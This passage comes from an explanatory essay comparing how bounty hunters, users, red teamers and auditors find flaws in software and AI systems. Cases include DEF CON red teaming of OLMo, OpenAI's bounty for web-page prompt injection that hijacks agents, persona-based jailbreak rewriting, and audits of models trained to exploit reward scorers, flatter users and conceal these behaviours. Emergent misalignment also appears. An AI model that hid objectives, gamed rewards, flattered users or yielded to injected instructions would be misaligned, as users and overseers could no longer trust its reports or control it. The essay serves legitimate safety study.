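| Average days from first report to repair | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |

In Chromium, the rediscovery rate was twice as high for stable releases as for development releases. But stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and their flaws stayed open to rediscovery about 6.5 times as long. If flaws in both had been equally easy to find, the gap in rediscovery rates should have been much wider. In Firefox, stable releases had more reporters but fewer rediscoveries, although somewhat faster repairs could explain part of this. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases because testers have already removed many of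 the easy ones.

Most rediscoveries came soon after the first report. The chance of another rediscovery fell steeply within days and then stayed low for a long time. This suggests that a browser has a limited number of easy-to-spot flaws, which several people find at about the same time, and others that can stay hidden for years.

Rediscovery rates also reflect where people look. Critical flaws had high rediscovery rates in both browsers, perhaps partly because companies pay more for them and more people search for them. But in Chromium, people rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than moderate or high-severity ones. Companies paid less for those flaws, so they were probably easier to find.

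### Why counting reports doesn't measure foresight

Attackers are known to have exploited 0.17% of the distinct flaws reported in Chromium and 0.37% of those reported in Firefox. A bounty hunter could report hundreds of genuine flaws without finding one that an attacker would have used, and someone who reported only one flaw might have prevented a serious attack.

These percentages don't measure how valid the reports were, because repairs prevent some of the attacks that the reports warned of. Attackers also try to keep their methods secret, so some of the other flaws may have led to undetected attacks. The share that attackers would have exploited without the reports is probably higher than 0.4%, but no one knows how much higher.

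The number of valid reports a group submits depends heavily on how many people searched and for how long. Google received 337 unique, valid reports about Chrome in 2024 and paid 137 researchers a total of $3.4 million (Google, 2025). That is about $10,000 per report, but these figures don't measure how many attacks the payments prevented.

### Twitter's bias bounty

The first public bounty for bias in an AI system covered the image-cropping algorithm that Twitter users had complained about in 2020. Twitter analysed the algorithm, partly withdrew it and then held the contest in 2021. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), participants received the model and its code, had one week to find harms, and had to add something substantial to Twitter's published analysis. The contest therefore tested what outsiders could find after both users and developers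 had looked.

According to two of the organisers, the submissions covered many biases besides race and gender, and some came from people with no expertise in machine learning. Five winners shared $7,000, and about 25 other participants received nothing. The Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against harmful AI, pointed out that the users who had first raised the problem also received nothing.

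The judges gave more points to harms that were severe, likely or affected many people. The League objected that this scoring discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The same objection applies to Andre's severity weights when they depend on how many users encounter a problem. Such weights help a company reduce the total number of failures, but they give testers little reason to investigate a failure that affects only passengers with powered wheelchairs.

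Opening a bias bounty to the public doesn't ensure that the people most likely to suffer from a flaw will take part. Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes launched between 2021 and 2024, and Twitter was the only company to have held one for its own AI tool. Four of the five were open to the public, but most of the winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. The US Department of Defense's 2024 contest on a language model required no coding experience, but a security professional won it. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

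### Paying for a better model

Judges need time to assess written submissions, and they can disagree about what counts as bias. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a bounty whose submissions a computer can assess. Anyone may submit a subgroup of people for whom the current model performs badly, along with a new model that does better for them.

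The computer tests the pair on data that it has kept back. Let μ be the subgroup's share of all cases and Δ the amount by which the new model reduces the error rate within the subgroup. If the improvement is real, the system uses the new model for the subgroup and the old one for everyone else, and the overall error rate changes as follows:

fall in overall error = μ × Δ

Suppose an airline uses a model to predict which passengers will need help with a connection. Wheelchair users make up 2% of passengers, and someone submits a model that reduces the error rate for them from 30% to 15%. The overall error rate falls by 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3 percentage points. If a later submission makes predictions for wheelchair users worse, the algorithm sends their cases back to an earlier version that made fewer errors for them.

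Requiring a better model excludes cases that nobody could get right, such as photographs of faces that are mostly covered. It also caps the total payout if the organiser pays in proportion to μ × Δ, the reduction in the overall error rate, because that rate can't fall below zero.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams, working on predictions from US census data. Nearly all the most successful teams combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine, and they reduced errors more than teams that relied on algorithms alone. So the students could contribute something that an automated search missed, even though they had no special access to the people in the data.

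One of the best teams submitted 15 successful improvements and reduced the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two, for men and for women, together covered everyone and accounted for 97% of the reduction, so the team had mainly replaced a weak model with a better one. It later found a more specific problem among people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business, and reduced their error rate from 22.6% to 14.5%. They made up only 0.2% of the cases, so the proposed payment rule would have paid about 350 times as much for the improvement for men, a weakness it shares with Twitter's scoring system.

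The method also depends on the data the organiser already has. If the airline has hardly any records of wheelchair users, a participant who knows that the model fails them has no way to prove it. Persistent errors for a group can show where the organiser needs better data, but only if the data include enough members of that group for someone to notice the errors. The bounty finds failures on familiar kinds of cases, and participants get no credit for predicting what will happen when people use the model in a new way.

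### Hackers test a language model

DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. The non-profit Humane Intelligence used data from the challenge in another contest in 2024. At the advanced level, participants had to predict how likely a given prompt was to make a language model break its rules. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the organisers scored these predictions on data the participants hadn't seen, using accuracy and the F-score, which combines precision and recall. Unlike most contests, which pay for examples of failures, this one paid participants for predicting them.

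The second DEF CON contest, in August 2024, was closer to a bug bounty. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, the participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a possible $10,000. To earn a reward, a participant had to show that the model's behaviour violated its documentation. The organisers deliberately made this easier by claiming that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model.

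A panel that included OLMo's developers judged the reports and sent most of them back at the first check, most often because the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure rather than evidence of a systematic flaw. Language models can respond differently to small changes in a request, so an approach that once got an airline's chatbot to promise a free flight might work nine times in ten or once in a thousand. The developers need to know which, so the tester could try 100 similar requests and report how many succeeded. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't leave out failed attempts.

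One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then introduced $50 rewards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants found they could mass-produce similar examples, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. After several discussions with the panel, the engineer learned to collect systematic evidence and won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the money paid out.

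Another participant, with a background in policy research and in testing neural networks, asked OLMo for legal advice, a use that the documentation seemed to allow. OLMo readily gave advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel changed the documentation to exclude legal advice.

This finding closely matched failures that had already happened. The AI Incident Database includes two cases in which lawyers submitted court documents containing rulings that a language model had made up. The policy researcher recognised that OLMo could cause the same harm. This was modest foresight, since the failure was new only for this model. It is unclear how much the change helped. McGregor and colleagues expect responsible users to heed the new documentation, but people who never read it can still ask OLMo for legal advice.

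Most participants worked more like the engineer, and the vast majority of reports concerned the filter for harmful content, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how much of the system they tested. McGregor and colleagues think the panel could judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar experience. Ordinary users would have raised a wider range of problems, some of which only a doctor or a lawyer could assess.

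Many reports also came from one mistake by the organisers. The filter should have refused when it detected a harmful request, but they had set it to ask OLMo to answer again with an instruction to refuse. Participants couldn't see this setting, and the panel discovered it while processing their reports. Anthropic similarly needed both users' complaints and its own engineers to trace its server bugs.

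### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, launched in April 2023, covered conventional security flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* notes that the company asked people to submit problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. The bounty had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, when OpenAI raised the highest reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI had rewarded nearly as many reports in that year as in the previous two, although it had released new products for people to test.

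OpenAI (2026) announced a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers, for example, text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it reveal private information. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. The programme excludes general methods of getting past a model's safeguards, but considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

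*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated forum post, criticises these rules as too narrow. OpenAI had rewarded only six safety reports when the post appeared, and the recent average reward was $250. The post favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people knew about the programme or that the company rejected too many reports. Without a public record of rejected reports, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The post also argues that a dangerous flaw deserves a reward even if it works only once. OpenAI's threshold spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that work 10% of the time, which could harm many people if repeated.

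MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024* reports that Google's AI bounty received about 150 reports that year and paid $55,000, and that one report in six led to an important improvement. In 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme with clearer rules. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* also describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $370 in 2024. The invited researchers may have found more serious flaws, or Google may have paid more for similar ones.

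According to the forum post, Google doesn't reward reports of false statements by its models. Under similar rules, a customer who discovered that an airline's chatbot had invented a refund rule would earn nothing. AI companies' bounties mostly cover flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they are poor evidence of who foresees ordinary mistakes.

Some findings never become public. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for defeating biological safeguards a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has a similar private programme with rewards of up to $35,000, according to the forum post. Secrecy is sensible when a report could help someone make a weapon, but it prevents independent researchers from comparing what participants found with what the companies' own red teams missed.

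### Reports written with AI

Language models have made it easy to write a detailed report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many of these reports that they ended their bounty at the start of 2026. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes the measures that lead developer Daniel Stenberg tried first. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped somewhat but not enough.

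The reports then improved. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April nearly everyone used AI to some degree, but worthless reports were no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports described real security flaws, the same share as in 2024 or slightly higher, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than twice that of earlier years. If the share of valid reports was the same as in 2024, curl would have been receiving over four times as many real security flaws. Stenberg expected the project to publish nearly 50 security flaws in 2026.

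It isn't clear why the quality of reports rose. Ending the payments may have driven away people who submitted reports in the hope of easy money, but AI models also became better at finding flaws. In a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific, developers of more than 20 other open-source projects told him they had seen the same trend. Some of those projects may never have paid for reports, in which case better models would be the more likely cause.

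Other programmes continued to struggle. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards the discovery of flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March (heise online, *Due to AI*). The software company Nextcloud suspended payments and began requiring proof that a person had checked each report. Google reduced its standard rewards for Chrome and asked for short, reproducible reports (ThaiCERT, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*). In August, Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

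If a maintainer needs an hour to check each report, finding one real flaw takes about seven hours when 15% of reports are valid and 50 hours when 2% are. At the lower rate, a volunteer may reasonably stop reading. Some platforms now use AI to sort reports too. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) reports that one of them, HackenProof, processes 70% of submissions without a human. This saves time, but an automatic sorter can reject a correct warning before any person sees it.

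AI may also be making bounty hunters more likely to find the same flaws as attackers. Stenberg notices very detailed duplicate reports, which suggests that people using similar tools find the same flaws. He points out that attackers can use those tools too. Bounty reports would then more often describe flaws that attackers are about to find, leaving developers less time to repair them. Outsiders who all rely on similar models would also add less variety to what a company's own staff can find. The browser data end in 2022, too early to show whether either change has happened.

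## Experiments that compare testers

Bounty hunters choose what to test and for how long, so their results can't show whether they find different flaws because of what they know or because of how companies pay them. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving different people the same system, time, pay and tools. Few studies do all of this. Some compare one group's findings only with other people's earlier work, and others change the testers' tools and tasks at the same time.

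### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Pay and instructions can matter a great deal even when testers have no special expertise. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied programs that sort web pages, for example by whether they contain hate speech. Such a program estimates the probability that a page belongs to a category, and its most dangerous errors are the confident ones, because nobody thinks to check them. The researchers paid online workers to submit pages that the program would get wrong, and they paid more when the program was more confident in its wrong answer.

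Suppose the full reward is 50 cents. If a worker finds a hateful page that the program gives a 2% probability of being hateful, the error is 0.98 and the worker earns 49 cents. The worker would earn about 28 cents if the probability were 45%. Workers therefore have a reason to look for pages that the program misjudges badly.

Participants found more errors than conventional checks did, and many more of the errors the model made confidently. The errors also tended to fall into coherent groups that the model had missed entirely, rather than being isolated exceptions. But the experiment compared two methods of finding errors, not two kinds of people, and developers might have done equally well under the same terms. An airline that rewarded customers for reporting its chatbot's confident mistakes would probably hear about more of them, but it wouldn't learn how often other customers encounter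 them.

### What users without technical training find

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) asked 17 people without technical training to audit a popular program that scores online comments for toxicity. The participants found problems that formal audits had already reported and others that had received little attention. The program tended to miss veiled hate speech that reinforces stigma and to flag slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. Members of these groups are likely to know how their group uses a word, so the findings fit the idea that users contribute knowledge of particular circumstances.

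The participants also had a tool that was not used in the earlier audits they were compared with. According to AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, each participant rated about 20 social media posts, and a model then predicted how that person would rate thousands more. The tool used these predictions to point out topics on which the participant and the program seemed to disagree. An expert with the same tool might have found the same problems. Disagreement also isn't always a sign of failure, since two people can reasonably give the same joke different scores.

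In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how users search without such a tool. The 23 participants looked for harmful results in Google Images during an interview, then kept a diary for 14 days of any harmful behaviour they found in algorithms. They submitted 160 reports with evidence, on subjects including race, gender, disability and religion. Their own experience of bias heavily influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted what they found.

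Money doesn't fully explain the participants' effort. The 23 participants earned $5 per report, up to $30 each, so at most 138 reports were paid and at least 22 were not. They were not typical users, because DeVos and colleagues invited people from marginalised groups first and told everyone that the study concerned harmful bias. The study also had no expert group, so it can show how users search but not whether they search better than auditors.

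*WeAudit* (2025) extended this approach to programs that generate images. Over three weeks, 45 people used an online platform to test the programs, report problems, and discuss and verify one another's findings. They found subtle failures that others had overlooked. The researchers also interviewed ten AI practitioners in industry, who considered the reports useful enough to act on, which a count of findings alone wouldn't have shown. But again, the study doesn't show what ten red teamers would have found in the same three weeks.

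### What changes when AI helps the auditors

The September 2026 study *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* compared the same people with and without AI help, for 12 minutes each way, as they tried to make a shopping chatbot fail. About half had the help first. The 71 participants were students on one university course, and most had never done any red teaming. One AI assistant suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the report.

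| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks that the students judged successful | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |

The same people reported far more failures with better tools, so researchers who give AI assistance only to their red teamers could easily mistake the effect of the tools for the effect of expertise. Chance also plays a large part in such short sessions. In both conditions, 35 of the 71 students had no success.

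It is unclear how much of the increase was real, because the students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they did so after seeing an AI assistant's opinion. The assistant flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students reported the same type of failure in 96% of those cases. Yet the students judged only 51 attacks successful. If they were right, at most 51 of the assistant's 275 flags were correct, a validity of no more than 0.19. If the assistant swayed them, some of the 51 may not have been failures either. Experts who read the conversations without knowing which condition they came from could have settled this.

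Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition and 4.4% of the time without help. The students may have learned from the suggestions they saw, and some said they had. But the flagging assistant also examined these attacks, so the students may just have become more willing to call them successful.

AI help widened each student's search more than it widened the group's. Even without it, the 71 students together tried every attack strategy and targeted every type of failure on the researchers' lists. With it, more students tried each strategy. A company with one auditor would gain from this, but a company with a large crowd might gain little. It could also lose some variety, since several students noticed that they had begun to imitate the suggestions. An industry practitioner the researchers interviewed similarly worried that generated attacks "converge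 upon averages". Assistance that lowers every tester's miss rate can still raise the covariance between those rates.

Students also put less of their own thought into the reports. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. A developer who receives ten such reports may believe that ten people independently described a problem, when one language model wrote all the descriptions.

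Some researchers have tried to reproduce the variety of human testers with language models. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful requests in the character of an expert, such as a political strategist, or of an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor. This could produce more successful attacks than a leading automated method without losing variety, though the size of the gain depended on the persona and the method. Differences in time, pay or tools do not affect comparisons between personas. But Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas only approximate real people's perspectives. A persona adds no information that the language model lacks, and no first-hand experience, such as having an airline damage one's wheelchair.

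### What auditors gain from access to the model

A company can give an auditor anything from an ordinary chat window to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how much this access matters. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, an objective the model would not reveal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

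The result is striking, but it rests on the fourth team alone, which had neither the weights nor the training data. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. Because the team lacked both, the experiment also can't show which mattered more. That distinction is important to a company willing to share only one of them.

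In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, then trained them all not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Because they used the same agent throughout, differences in auditors' skill can't explain the results.

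| What the agent could do in addition to chatting | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

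The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Each used a second language model to write a varied set of prompts. When the agent used the same three techniques but had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than by chatting, so the number and variety of prompts seem to have mattered more than the technique. These tools still allow more than a normal chat window does, and a customer on an airline's website could not use them.

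Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence because it neglected a tool, couldn't tell relevant results from noise or didn't turn a clue into a guess. Access helps an auditor less if they can't interpret what it reveals. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have gained more from the tools.

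These results don't contradict those of Marks and colleagues. None of the tools in *AuditBench* let the agent search the training data, which may have been the human teams' main advantage. The scoring also differed from the measures used for experts' predictions. *AuditBench* counted an investigation as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, so an agent could succeed with nine wrong guesses, a validity of only 0.1. Those wrong guesses would matter to a developer who had to check all ten.

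Even a weak tool can be useful if it finds different problems than other methods do. Summaries from the automated audit slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate. But with them, the agent discovered that a model deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 when it only chatted with the model. Chatting alone was better at revealing a hidden concern about animal welfare, succeeding in 60 investigations compared with 37 with the summaries.

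The value of access also depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power separately. Their auditor was a small neural network that they trained for each task.

| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries and computing power |
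| Detect that a developer has passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect lies by large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

By this reasoning, an auditor who wants to know whether an airline's chatbot offers some customers worse rebooking options should ask for more queries before the weights, but one who suspects the airline of tampering with the answers needs to look inside the system. For kinds of lie the auditor had not been trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

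The models in the first two tasks were far smaller than a chatbot, and the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have. Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that one resource can partly replace another than of how much of each an auditor needs.

### Three methods on the same applications

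The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared testing methods in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each performed one or more of three tasks: planning travel, planning meals, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

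In model testing, an engineer ran a short list of fixed prompts, such as one asking how the recommended travel route would change for a friend in a wheelchair. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. Field testers used the applications for everyday purposes, such as planning a trip of their choice. Trained annotators then rated the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

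NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, one per task. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. The combined score is the average of the annotators' and testers' scores.

| Method and source of score | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
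| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |

A different method gave each application its highest score. Model testing alone would have made the travel application look almost free of problems and the meal planner look risky. Field testing would have made the television application look the worst of the three, although NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed.

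Much of the disagreement comes from who gave the scores. On the annotators' scores alone, red teaming was slightly riskier than field testing for all three applications, by 0.17 to 0.46 points. Field testing came first for television only because the testers rated the application no better than middling for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers.

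Annotators nevertheless recorded some rule violations in the same application's field tests. Viewers and annotators may both have been right, because NIST counted withholding permitted information as a violation, as well as revealing a spoiler. A viewer would call an evasive answer unhelpful, while an annotator would record a broken rule. Viewers may also have failed to recognise spoilers for episodes they had not seen.

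The meal planner's poor result in model testing is harder to explain. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Branching Out* that users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, that the application may have handled automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. Only eight prompts were about meals, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people would request.

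Greenberg and colleagues also had small samples, with questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and they did not estimate the uncertainty of the scores. The red teamers were volunteers with an interest in the subject. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online event open to any adult living in the United States, in which 457 people enrolled. The field testers were closer to ordinary users, but a wrong travel plan had no real consequences for them.

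NIST did not follow the applications into real use or compare the scores with later failures, so the pilot did not test foresight. The scores also average many ratings, so they can't be used to count the distinct failures each method found or how many it shared with the others. With a list of failures from each method and a record of what went wrong after release, NIST could calculate thoroughness and validity for all three. The programme is continuing, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

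### Asking people to predict

In all of these experiments, people searched for failures by using the system. Only a few studies have asked people to predict a result before seeing it. One concerned emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected.

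The survey is good evidence that experts can miss an important kind of failure. It is weaker evidence about how well they predict in general, because researchers are more likely to run and report such a survey when they have a surprising result. A fair test would include many experiments, including ones with expected results, and ask participants for probabilities so that researchers could calculate a Brier score. The survey also had no comparison group. Users might have done worse than the experts, and a few might have done better by luck.

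For users, the most relevant question is whether they can tell which requests a model will get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked what this implied about its performance on a different question. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks.

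People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't always follow the same pattern. A traveller who sees a chatbot work out a complicated fare correctly may assume it can also count the days until a refund deadline, which would be a sensible assumption about a human travel agent. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong.

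In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined whether models fail on the questions people consider hard. The models did find those questions harder, so people could foresee errors to some extent. But the models also made mistakes on easy questions, and no question was easy enough for users to safely stop checking. Newer models declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, which people often failed to notice.

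The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date. People's habits of judgement may have changed less. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their role and experience had not changed.

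## Independent audits

In the auditing experiments, researchers had planted the hidden behaviours, so they could check the auditors' answers. Auditors of commercial products have no known answers to check against, and people can rarely find out later how well an audit predicted problems in use. A program that warns hospitals about sepsis is an exception.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals used, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

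Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%).

The model identified 33% of sepsis cases (its thoroughness, in the terms used for testers), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its validity). Staff would therefore have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. These figures overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the cases it identified were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

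The two AUC figures differ mainly because Epic and the auditors defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the auditors, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The auditors used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

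Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, so the auditors detected this failure rather than foresaw it. Their result implied that the model would also perform poorly at other hospitals, which proved only partly right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version measured AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so some hospitals got roughly the performance Epic had advertised.

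In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results supported the developer's claim.

| | Version 1, 2018–19 | Version 2, 2024–25 |
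|---|---|---|
| AUC that Epic reported | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC that auditors measured at Michigan | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 12% | 13% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second chose an alert threshold that would catch 60% of cases. The second study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so if they count as missed, version 2 caught about 42%.

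Wong, Currey and colleagues say the new version addressed earlier criticisms of Epic's methods, though Epic may have had other reasons for the revision. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan audit.

### Did the companies that auditors named fix their errors?

Naming a company when publishing its audit results may pressure it to act. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, used portraits of members of parliament, chosen to balance gender and skin colour. All three programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February.

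*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the gap in error rates between the groups for which each program did best and worst.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
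| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that companies can fix such errors quickly when they want to, but weaker evidence that being named prompted the fixes. Amazon and Kairos were not named, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved too. The named companies may also have improved more on portraits like those in the test than on their customers' photographs.

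The choice of measure also mattered here. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

The audit tested only how well programs guess gender, but it pointed to a wider problem. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. These results support the auditors' general warning, but they come from another test rather than a record of failures in use, so they don't show how often the programs harmed anyone.

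### New York's hiring law

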